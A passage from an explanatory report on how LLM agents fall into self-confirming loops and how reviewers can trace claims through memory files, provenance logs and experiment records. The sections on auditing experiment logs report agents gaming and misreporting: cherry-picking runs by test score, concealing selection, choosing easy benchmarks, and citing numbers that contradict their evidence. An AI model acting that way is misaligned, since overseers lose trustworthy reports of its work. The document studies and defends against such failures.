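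The check against retrieved evidence was the only one to do well on both criteria. Correction using the answer key would have reached 0.97, so retrieval achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain. The check lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 answers that Haiku had approved, but none of the 15 correct ones among them. Fifteen is a small sample, and a larger one might well include a correct answer that the check would reject.

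Claude and GPT models in a new context could rate the code patches accurately because they had enough material to work out the answer. But if an obscure factual question depends on a date or name that the model never learned, reasoning can't recover it. Loops are often like the factual questions, because the records needed to check them are gone or never existed.

### Why the panel helped so little

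A panel of judges works best when they make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. The errors of the two strongest judges in this test had a correlation of 0.69. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the two have correlation *c*, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2(1+c)}{2} \qquad (17)$$

Averaging *n* independent judges would give σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = 2/(1 + *c*), which is about 1.2 for a correlation of 0.69. The second judge is worth a fifth of an independent one. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't rescue the panel. If every pair had a correlation of 0.69, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5 independent judges. (This is a calculation from the published correlation, and it assumes that all the judges' errors have equal variance.)

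Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the judges share with the agent. The panel's errors had a correlation of 0.33 with Haiku's, about the same as for GPT-5.4 alone. When the three judges were unanimous, they were right only 21% of the time. The researchers also used the correct answers, which an agent in everyday use would not have, to find the best way of combining the three judges. This raised the panel's correlation with the truth to 0.42, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.30 with Haiku's.

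All three judges belong to one model family, however, so the test is weak evidence about a panel drawn from several developers. Song's results suggest that such a panel would have at least some different gaps. The test also covers a single set of memories, and judges might do better on easier questions. Within that set, the ranking was stable. When the researchers selected a checker on two-thirds of the answers and tried it on the rest, retrieval ranked first each time.

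### Checks that bring new evidence

Factual questions favour retrieval, because looking up the answer comes close to reading the answer key. An agent that writes database queries or plans a project rarely has a page to consult. *Memory Reward Inflation* therefore tried a cheaper check on the BIRD agent, whose self-graded memory was wrong so often. A program flags a stored query if it

- fails, times out or gives different results when run twice,
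- returns nothing although the question expects an answer, or
- filters on a name that doesn't appear in the question.

The last of these is a direct sign of a loop, because the agent may have copied the name from an earlier memory it wrongly trusted. None of the tests requires the correct answer or another model call.

Of the answers the program flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored answers. The program missed most of the wrong answers, because a query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Lowering the grades of the flagged memories still raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, with a clear gain in both. The same approach works wherever an answer has consequences that a program can observe. For example, a program can detect code that fails to compile, a citation that does not exist, or mismatched units in a calculation.

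Running a tool doesn't by itself make a check independent. Suppose an agent misreads "within 30 days" as 30 working days, then writes both the code and its tests on that basis. The tests could fail for other reasons, but they can't reveal the misreading, because their expected dates come from the same belief as the code. Testing against dates from past invoices would reveal it. A search tool whose index includes the agent's own reports may also return the agent's claim as if it came from someone else.

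### Is the blindness structural?

Liu (2026) argues in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that models will still tend to miss their own errors as they improve. Liu considers 22 properties intrinsic to agents built on language models. One is a bias towards confirming their own output, since the model that judges the output is the one that produced it. Liu calls this bias "a structural property of self-evaluation" and "not a training deficiency".

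The paper reports more than 40,000 trials, but none of its four sets of experiments tests this claim. The experiments measure how well agents pass on information, whether they recover from failures, what happens when several write to the same files, and how well they do small computing tasks. Liu also observes that failing components always reported that they were working. But the paper uses "silent failure" only for faults that only later measurement reveals, so a fault that the agent itself reported would not have counted.

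Experiments support the view that the blind spot comes from a fault in training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in training examples. The typical example in ordinary instruction sets had none. In two large sets of text generated by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell from 90% to 22%.

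Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no change to the weights, reduced the blind spot of the original 14 models by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases when it continued from an error in its own reply, 79.3% when it continued from "Wait" after the error, and 89.4% in its thinking mode. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot. Since one added word removes most of the blind spot, it can't be an inevitable result of a model judging its own words.

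But when Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating the risk of its own code, it did not consistently become less lenient. Tsui's main tests use planted errors, which the reasoning models had not argued themselves into, whereas the models in Khullar and colleagues' coding tests rated work they had produced. A model may readily correct a planted "1 + 1 = 3" in its reply and still defend a patch that it spent several paragraphs designing.

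Both studies rely largely on models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Neither tested an agent on a long task with repeated compaction, where a loop has the most time to grow. Khullar and colleagues mention this gap as a limitation.

"Structural" also covers two different claims. One is that models check text in their own turn less strictly, a habit that the evidence so far suggests training and a change of format can weaken. The other is that a checker cannot supply evidence it doesn't have, which is true of any reviewer, human or machine. After Tsui's additional training, Llama-3.1-8B still corrected only 23% of the errors in its own replies on the hardest set of problems, and 30% of the same errors in a user's message. Most of the remaining failures therefore did not depend on whose message contained the error.

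Better models may still escape more loops by gathering evidence. A reviewer cannot work out from the import agent's notes alone how many rows the parser loses, but it can notice that nobody has counted them. A model with access to the data can then count them.

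## Tracing a claim through workspace records

An agent's files can hold dozens of entries in favour of a claim but almost no evidence for it. To find out how much evidence there is, a reviewer traces each entry back to the original observations behind it, if there are any.

### The procedure

1. Save an untouched copy of the logs and of every file the agent reads or writes, before asking the agent any questions. A running agent overwrites its notes, and one that learns of the review may tidy them. If the reviewer also stores a hash of each file (a short code that changes when any byte of the file changes), others can confirm later that the copy is intact.
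2. List the claims that the current plan depends on. For each step of the plan, ask what would have to be true for the step to be worth doing. The rest of the notes can wait.
3. Find where each claim first appears. Agents reword their notes, so search for the subject as well as the exact phrase. For files under version control, the program Git can list the saved versions that added or removed a given phrase.
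4. Label every entry that bears on the claim. An observation reports something from outside the agent, such as a tool result or a user's message. An inference adds a conclusion that its sources did not contain, and a restatement adds nothing.
5. Link each entry to what the agent had read when it wrote it, which means everything in its context window at that step.
6. Follow the links back and count the root observations, each one once.
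7. Check those observations against the outside world. Find out whether each result is accurate, whether it bears on the claim, and whether there is an obvious test that nobody ran.

The labels have to come from comparing each entry with its sources, because an agent can write "verified" beside a guess. A model can make the comparison, but the one Min and Chen used tended to mark supported entries as unsupported, so a reviewer should check a sample by hand.

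Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of link in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents: those the software recorded during the run, those a person or model inferred afterwards, and those the agent declared itself. They rate declared links as the weakest. An agent's stated reasons are also declarations, since it may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. The survey also separates influence from support. A false memory or a tool result can change what an agent does without justifying it.

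### Seven entries and one observation

The table shows an invented example of a memory file for the nightly import. The agent retrieves entries by search, so it reads only a few at a time. The claim under review is that the date parser is losing the missing rows.

| Entry | Text | What the agent had read | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tuesday, new parser: 40 rows missing. Monday, old parser: 52." | The import program's report for both nights | Observation |
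| 2 | "The parser rewrite is reducing the losses." | Entry 1 | Inference |
| 3 | "Root cause: date parser. Fix partly working." | Entries 1 and 2 | Inference |
| 4 | "Missing rows usually mean a parser fault." | Entry 3 | Inference |
| 5 | "Parser diagnosis reviewed and confirmed." | Entries 2 and 3 | Restatement |
| 6 | "From the reporting agent: the import's date parser drops rows." | Entries 4 and 5 | Restatement |
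| 7 | "Input files: 10,400 rows on Monday, 8,000 on Tuesday." | A row count of both files | Observation |

Six of the seven entries support the diagnosis. They come from two agents, and one of them reports a review. To count the evidence behind them, let *O*(*e*) be the outside results that the agent had in view when it wrote entry *e*, and *P*(*e*) the earlier entries it had read. The root observations behind *e* are then

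$$R(e)=O(e)\cup\bigcup_{p\in P(e)}R(p) \qquad (18)$$

For entry 1, *R* contains only the import program's report. Entries 2 to 6 add no outside results, so they have the same root. The evidence for the claim is the union of the six sets, which contains only that report. An agent that counted each entry as separate evidence would make the same mistake as the agent that counted a single passed test four times.

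Entry 7 comes from a different source and weakens the case. The import lost 52 of 10,400 rows on Monday and 40 of 8,000 on Tuesday. The loss rate was exactly 0.5% on both days, so the report in entry 1 is accurate but is not evidence that the rewrite helped. The agent had all four numbers in its store but never retrieved entry 7 while working on the diagnosis.

The remaining check is against evidence from outside the records, so the reviewer runs the import again and counts the rows before and after the parser. If 8,000 go in and 8,000 come out, the parser loses none of them, and the reviewer looks for the loss in a later stage of the import.

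Equation (18) gives an upper limit, since an agent doesn't use everything it reads. If a disk-space warning had been in the context window when the agent wrote entry 5, it would count as a root until the reviewer removed it as irrelevant. With complete logs, a count of zero means that the claim isn't based on any observation from the agent's own work. If the count is higher, a reviewer still has to read each result to judge whether it is relevant.

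### What the logs must contain

The trace of the import file was easy because the table had a column for what the agent had read. Most agents' files have no such column, and a reviewer has to reconstruct it from logs. The software around the agent needs to keep

- the raw result of every tool call, with the command and the time,
- every read from memory and every write to it, including which entries each search returned,
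- each summary together with the history it replaced, and
- an identifier for every entry that survives the entry's deletion.

An entry's identifier needs to outlast the entry. If entry 4 is based on entry 3, and someone deletes entry 3 along with its identifier, entry 4 seems to have no source and could pass for an original finding. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues tag each stored trace with the identifiers of all the rules that were in the agent's context when it produced the trace, and keep those tags after the rules are gone. A rule that the agent rewrites or merges gets a new identifier.

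Few reviewers will have all of this, but partial records can still settle some questions.

| Missing record | What a reviewer can still do |
|---|---|
| Raw tool results | Check whether the agent ran a relevant tool at all before it first stated the claim. Run the tool again, if the world hasn't changed since. |
| Memory reads | Rule out any source that is newer than the entry. Look for shared wording and shared mistakes, which suggest copying. |
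| The history before compaction | Treat the summary as a single inference, however many statements it contains, and look for their sources in files that the agent saved earlier. |
| Identifiers of deleted entries | Search backups and version history. Record an entry without a known source as "origin unknown", not as an observation. |

Boucle's reviewer could rule out a measurement behind the 99.8% figure even without a log, because the project had no recall test. The lack of any test that could produce a figure is stronger evidence that it wasn't measured than a missing log entry is.

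These methods assume that the agent can't edit its own logs. The tracing systems covered by *From Agent Traces to Trust* are not reported to sign their traces or otherwise make changes detectable, so anyone relying on a trace has to trust whoever holds it. Sending the log somewhere the agent has no write access is a simple precaution.

### Standards and tools

The common vocabulary for this kind of record is PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It has three basic classes: entities (things such as files), activities (processes that use or create them) and agents (whoever is responsible). In the import file, entries 1 and 2 are entities, and the model call that used entry 1 and generated entry 2 is an activity. To trace a claim, a reviewer goes from an entry to the call that generated it, then to whatever that call used, and so on.

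PROV describes how something came about but not whether it is justified. It has no relation for one statement supporting or contradicting another, so the survey adds both. Software can log the "used" and "generated" links automatically, but someone has to read the statements to judge whether one supports another.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language-model agents. A developer adds one line of code above each tool and a wrapper around the model. The open-source program Flowcept then saves every tool result, response and full prompt, including any memory entries in the prompt, and links these records in a graph. The published data model has no separate class for memory entries, so the developer would have to add identifiers for them.

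The researchers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, tried it on a metal 3D printing system. For each layer, a physics model scores several control settings and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. The agent also reads its earlier decisions when it chooses, so one bad choice could affect thousands of later ones. A user can query the graph to find where a wrong value originated and which decisions it passed through. The demonstration was preliminary. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, and the researchers did not measure how many real errors a reviewer would find.

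Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires each record of a model call to name the operation and the provider, and recommends recording the number of tokens. The model's input and output messages and its system instructions are opt-in because they are likely to contain private information. The software may also truncate messages. A default trace can therefore show that the agent made a call at 02:14 and read 9,000 tokens without preserving any of the text. Anyone who expects to trace claims later has to turn on content recording beforehand.

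These conventions are still changing. The version described here is marked "Development", and according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the work has moved to its own repository. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the current version also covers memory operations.

Memory products differ in how much of a trail they leave. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several of them with its own system, which keeps a citation for each item. By its account, ByteRover keeps a record for each entry and Supermemory keeps the piece of source text, while MemGPT has only its raw log. Mastra keeps nothing once it has rewritten its observations. (A competitor drew up this comparison, so it is worth checking against each product's documentation.)

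*MoM* (2026), short for "Memory of Memory", builds a store on top of a provenance ledger so that an agent can look up which statements currently hold and where they came from. This works well when each incoming fact is clearly labeled. On natural histories, it does worse than sorting through the retrieved records at the time of reading. The paper attributes this to difficulty extracting facts from free text and matching different names for the same thing. A reviewer has the same trouble matching names in the third step of the procedure, when "the date parser", "the import bug" and "the known issue" may all refer to one claim.

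No one can yet say which of these tools traces claims best. *From Agent Traces to Trust* catalogues the available benchmarks and finds none that tests a complete chain from source to conclusion.

### Two measurements to make first

Two quicker measurements can show whether a full trace is likely to be worthwhile. Both come from reports by people who run agents. Each report covers one team's own system and has no controlled comparison, so the reports are more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating the harm.

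One measure is the share of the text loaded at the start of a session that the agent itself wrote. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) comes from a two-person calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI roles. Nine of them each loaded between 9 and 122 kilobytes of their own writing from session files every time they started. Three roles whose files the business had emptied loaded 2 to 3 kilobytes. The first audit missed the largest file because it covered only the usual directory. The team then searched by content and checked which files the start-up procedure loads.

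Emptying one file did not always keep an agent's loaded context small. One role loaded both a session file and a status file at every start. Its session file was down to 2 kilobytes, but its status file had grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. A reviewer therefore has to add up the sizes of everything the agent loads.

The business published sizes rather than shares, but the shares are easy to calculate. If a role loads a 120-kilobyte journal and 60 kilobytes of instructions written by people, two-thirds of what it reads at the start is its own writing. Tool output that the agent pasted in unchanged should not count towards its share. The report, which was written by an AI agent from the same system, acknowledges that size measures exposure and not harm. Its evidence of harm consists of a few incidents. In one session, an agent gave a wrong answer three times because it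 relied on an outdated line in its own file, and got it right only by going to the original source.

The other measurement compares a summary with the raw transcript of the same period. The reviewer lists the corrections, failed commands and wrong predictions in the transcript, then counts how many appear in the summary. *Your Agent Doesn't Have a Capability Problem. It Has a Memory Problem* (Saville, 2026) describes a nightly program that extracted lessons from an agent's daily summaries. After one busy day, it found four lessons, though Saville expected about twenty. In one illustration, a user had told the agent never to indent a certain type of file with tabs, because they can break the file without warning. The summary recorded this as "Handled config formatting". It left out a wrong assumption that had wasted forty minutes.

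Saville then had the program read full transcripts, and says this works. The post gives no count from that busy day's transcripts, so the figure of twenty remains an estimate.

Douglas, in *My AI was lying to itself about remembering things*, found a more extreme case in an agent that contributes to open-source projects. A separate model call wrote the agent's memories from only the first 8,000 characters of the agent's own commentary, without any tool results. It produced entries such as "Investigated several repositories." After Douglas gave this call the commands, their output and access to the files, one of the new entries named a specific code contribution that another project had accepted. Douglas repaired several other faults at the same time and wrote the post after only a few cycles, so we can't tell from it how much this change improved the agent's work.

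Douglas also found a false record that the agent had not written. When the context window filled up, the software deleted old messages and inserted a notice that read, "Earlier context has been consolidated into your observations above." Nothing had been consolidated, because consolidation only happened when the agent slept. The agent received this notice four or five times per cycle. A reviewer who labels every message from the software as an observation would accept the notice as fact.

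### Three rates for a whole memory store

Tracing follows one claim at a time. For a store with hundreds of rules, Wang and colleagues define three rates in an appendix. A parent of a new rule is any stored rule that was in the agent's context when it produced the traces behind the new one. The reviewer also needs some fixed test for flagging a rule as probably harmful. For a newly written rule, let *C* be the event that at least one parent carries a flag, *A* that the new rule gets a flag itself, and *W* that the agent admits it to memory unchanged. Then

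$$q=\Pr(C),\qquad \alpha=\Pr(A\mid C),\qquad \eta=\Pr(W\mid A\cap C) \qquad (19)$$

The exposure rate is *q*, α is the rate of flagged output given exposure, and η is the rate at which flagged rules with flagged parents enter memory. Their product is the probability that all three events occur:

$$\Pr(C\cap A\cap W)=q\,\alpha\,\eta \qquad (20)$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 200 new rules. Sixty have a flagged parent, 27 of those 60 are flagged themselves, and the agent stores 18 of the 27. The rates are 60/200 = 0.30, 27/60 = 0.45 and 18/27 = 0.67, and their product is 18/200, or 0.09. The agent may also store flagged rules that have no flagged parent, so at least 9% of the 200 rules are both flagged and stored.

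The separate rates can point to different faults. A high *q* means that flagged rules reach much of the agent's work, and a high η means that the filter on new rules lets most of the bad ones through. α is harder to interpret because it has to be compared with the rate for the 140 rules that had no flagged parent. If 21 of those were flagged, their rate is 0.15, and rules with a flagged parent are three times as likely to be flagged.

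A difference that large can arise even if no error passes from parent to child. Suppose 30 of the 60 exposed rules came from hard tasks, but only 10 of the 140 unexposed ones did.

| Tasks behind the rule | Flagged, with a flagged parent | Flagged, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Easy | 3 of 30 (10%) | 13 of 130 (10%) |
| All | 27 of 60 (45%) | 21 of 140 (15%) |

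Within each kind of task, rules with a flagged parent are flagged as often as rules without one. Rules from hard tasks are just more likely both to be flagged and to have a flagged parent. To test whether flagged parents cause flagged children, a researcher could withhold the flagged rules from a random half of the tasks and compare how often the resulting rules are flagged in each half.

The association that Wang and colleagues found between suspect rules and suspect ancestors depends on two thresholds. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent had retrieved it in at least three test episodes and succeeded at least five percentage points less often in those episodes than in the others. The association appeared in most of the six settings, and the largest gap in flag rates was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores.

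The paper doesn't give the number of rules in each group or explain how it obtained its error bars, and its authors had not rechecked the totals against the underlying logs. The group without a flagged parent includes rules whose parents were never tested. The results also don't give separate estimates of α and η, because the audit covers only rules the agent had already stored.

The test for flagging is also noisy. If an agent succeeds half the time regardless of what it retrieves, a harmless rule with only three episodes has a 50% chance of being flagged, because one success in three is low enough to trigger a flag. Random flags alone would tend to hide a link between parents and children. But a parent and its child often concern the same kind of task, so the agent may retrieve both in the same episodes, and the same unlucky failures would flag both. Shared episodes and hard tasks could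 explain some or all of the 55-point gap.

### When tracing gives the wrong answer

A trace can overcount evidence by treating a restatement as a new observation. In the import file, entry 6 comes from another agent. Without a log of what that agent had read, the entry would be counted as a second, independent finding. An agent's own words can also come back marked as a tool result, because opening a notes file is a tool call. A tool result should count as a root only if it reports something other than what the agent wrote.

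Two entries that contain the same misspelling or wrong number probably have a common source. Editors of old manuscripts use shared errors in the same way to work out which copy came from which. However, observations with separate roots can still share a fault. If a test uses the wrong input file, running it ten times produces ten tool results but no more evidence than running it once. A reviewer should therefore group the roots by the instrument and data behind them.

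The opposite error is to find too little evidence for a true claim. The agent may have seen good evidence that nobody logged, or the model may have learned the fact in training. For example, an agent can give the standard port number for a common database without looking it up, so tracing that claim through the records won't lead to a source.

In Saville's example, the user did warn the agent about tabs, but someone who had only the daily summary would find no source for the rule against them. If that person deleted every rule without a source, the agent would lose a correct instruction and might start producing broken files again. When a reviewer can't find a claim's source and the logs have gaps, they should mark the claim as unverified, then test it or ask the user.

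## Auditing an experiment log

An agent that runs its own experiments can form a self-confirming loop even when its log accurately records what each program printed. The agent chose the experiments, the measure of success and the results to keep. If those choices favour its hypothesis, the remaining results will support the hypothesis even if it is false. Tracing a claim back to the original observations won't reveal this, so a reviewer also has to find the observations that the agent left out.

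### Twenty runs of a worthless idea

In a constructed example, an agent wants to make an image classifier more accurate and suspects that showing it the training images in a different order will help. The idea is worthless. But accuracy varies by chance, and each run has a 5% chance of beating the old classifier by enough to count as a success. The agent makes 20 runs. If they are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is

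$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64 \qquad (21)$$

The agent saves any success to memory, but it blames the failures on bad settings and doesn't save them. Suppose it does the same with nine more worthless ideas. About ten of its 200 runs succeed by chance. When the agent plans its next project, it finds ten successes and no failures in its memory.

Suppose an idea that really helped would succeed in 80% of runs. A success in a single run planned in advance would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16. If a reviewer knows only that at least one of 20 runs succeeded, the ratio is

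$$\frac{1-0.2^{20}}{1-0.95^{20}}\approx1.6 \qquad (22)$$

The complete log would be enough to answer the question. A useful idea should have succeeded in about 16 of the 20 runs, so a single success is strong evidence that the idea isn't useful.

Selection inflates scores in the same way. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of 5,024 coding-agent runs, reports a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks for a single score on 58 tasks. If that noise follows a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 20 identical agents will on average score 2.9 tasks above its true level, an apparent gain of five percentage points. Three modified agents in the study came first in their initial comparisons. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10 points, and even the largest did not pass a test across software projects.

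Agents do build on false successes. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of them. Among results that the agents read as no improvement, later experiments built on 20%. In 150 chip-design experiments, the agents' verdicts mattered much less. They built on 52% of the supposed improvements, of which 29% were real, and on 60% of the results they considered no improvement. (Building on a result that set no record can be sensible, so these shares don't measure wasted work.)

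### Rebuilding the list of runs

An audit starts with a complete list of runs, drawn from records the agent didn't write, such as the job scheduler's log, the compute bill, output folders and saved models. For each run, the reviewer notes the times, code version, dataset, settings, metric and result. The list should include cancelled runs, since the agent may have stopped them because they were going badly. The bill helps reveal gaps in the list. If the agent reports three two-hour runs and the bill covers 40 hours, 34 hours are unaccounted for.

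The reviewer then compares the runs the agent made with the runs it reported. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Correcting for the selection removed most of the claimed improvement.

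Each reported number also has to come from the run it is said to describe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check, and accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The researchers' program also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right result. It certified 85 claims, of which people judged 78 traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number isn't necessarily wrong.

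The papers came from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems. A language model judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, and in 85 of them it found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 5 failed, but only four by GPT-6 Astra did, and none of Astra's had such numbers. These rates depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with a different judge, twice as many passed as before.

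An auditor also needs to check the written conclusion against the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents were told to look for the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped.

### When the agent made each choice

With the full list of runs, a reviewer can date each choice of metric, dataset and stopping point and see which results the agent already had when it made that choice. The code's version history shows when the scoring script changed. If the agent switched metrics after a disappointing result, the reviewer should score every run with both metrics.

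Stopping points matter because each time an agent tests its results, it has another chance of getting a false positive. If it tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, a 5% false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

The choice of evaluation date can also affect a reported score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that agents raised a retrieval system's score to 1.82 times that of a hand-tuned version. That result comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the paper discloses that it is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the hand-tuned score is the same for every date, the average is about 1.6 times the hand-tuned score, which is still a large gain.

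Choices made before any results can also be bad. In the same project, the agent never questioned the metric it was given, and design decisions from early runs carried over to all later runs.

### Whether the test could have failed

For each test, the reviewer asks what the result would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the agent with the image classifier tries its new order and also trains for twice as long. Accuracy would probably rise even if the order made no difference, so the rise doesn't support the hypothesis.

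The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem with a game in which players propose sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. A player who has seen that 2, 4, 6 fits may guess that the rule is rising even numbers. Trying 8, 10, 12 can't distinguish this from a rule that allows any rising numbers, but trying 1, 2, 3 can. When language models played similar games in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), those that mostly tried examples that fitted their current guess succeeded less often. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that such examples can still refute a guess if the true rule is narrower. If the rule were even numbers below ten, for example, 8, 10, 12 would fail and show that the guess was wrong.

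### Repeating the decisive run

The last step is to repeat the decisive run on data that was not used in the search. The reviewer freezes the code, the metric and the success threshold beforehand. A worthless idea that succeeded once by luck then has only a 5% chance of succeeding again.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. It refined its method on results from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

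Gains are often smaller on new data but don't disappear. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents' gains fell by two-thirds on a later year of data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation, and the best program beat the existing production system by a factor of about ten on held-out data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on old benchmarks have mostly carried over to new tests. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was over 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

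Held-out data stops being untouched once anyone uses it to choose between methods. *Contain, Conform, Compare* reports that the developers of its kit have nearly used up their supply of validated tasks.

### Two automated research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task for the systems, predicting whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the systems' language models would not have seen it in training.

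The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, listed in random order under meaningless names. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the best previous score on each dataset, and 18.0% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time.

The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to detect training on test data. A method that hadn't trained on that data should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%. They found no such leakage. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, and some of the finished papers didn't disclose this. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% test accuracy in three of its 20 runs.

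To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid measures and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently favoured the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory was influenced by the order of the instructions, and when one particular measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 30 to 60% of runs, depending on the setting.

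The clearest fault was selecting results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of only their test scores. A system that selects on training and validation results should still choose the same experiment. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and it chose the bottom-ranked experiment 49.0% of the time, which it had never done before the reversal.

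The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
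| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The logs and code clearly helped this auditor. Because the auditor was a language model, the result doesn't show how well a human expert would do with either set of documents, or which faults a better auditor could find with the logs. The researchers always supplied logs and code together, so we don't know how much each helped. They also planted some faults by hand, including leaked test data, and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may leave less evidence in the logs.

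When given logs and code, the auditor detected 78.3% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than one in four flags would be correct. The flags can help select projects for a person to examine, but a flag alone isn't enough to reject a project.

### Whether agents revise their hypotheses

An agent that readily gave up a hypothesis after contrary results would be less likely to get stuck in a loop. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the reasoning in a sample of traces. In 68% of these traces, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief,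 and in 26% it revised one after a refutation. Claude's labels agreed well with human labels on 25 traces.

These figures don't measure how often agents revised a belief when they should have, because some traces may have contained nothing that called for a change. Agents also ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of traces), where they generally performed best.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested revision more directly by editing the data to support a different answer. The agents followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

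An agent can also reject one false belief and then defend another. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to distinguish two kinds of particle by when their light reached a simulated detector. Five of the agents received a false claim about which particle produces more early light, and all five rejected it because of their data. One of them then chose a different measure and justified it with statements that its own tables contradict. In 7 of 28 episodes, including some with other models, an agent reached a result that looked right but gave a faulty explanation.

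Eulig's remedy for claims that go too far is to test them just outside the conditions the agent studied. Three agents had computed a measure that separated two types of particle well at 10 metres, averaging 0.92 for one and 0.69 for the other. At 25 metres, it averaged 0.51 for both.

If agents have to write down their beliefs, a reviewer can at least see whether those beliefs change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work never explicitly revised a belief. Another agent had to give each hypothesis a probability before and after testing it, and some of these probabilities crossed 50%.

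### Giving up too early

An agent can also abandon a hypothesis too readily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing power to write a paper. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

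The agents revised their claims. One dropped its planned main finding after an early test showed no effect, and later ran a comparison that overturned the finding that replaced it. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

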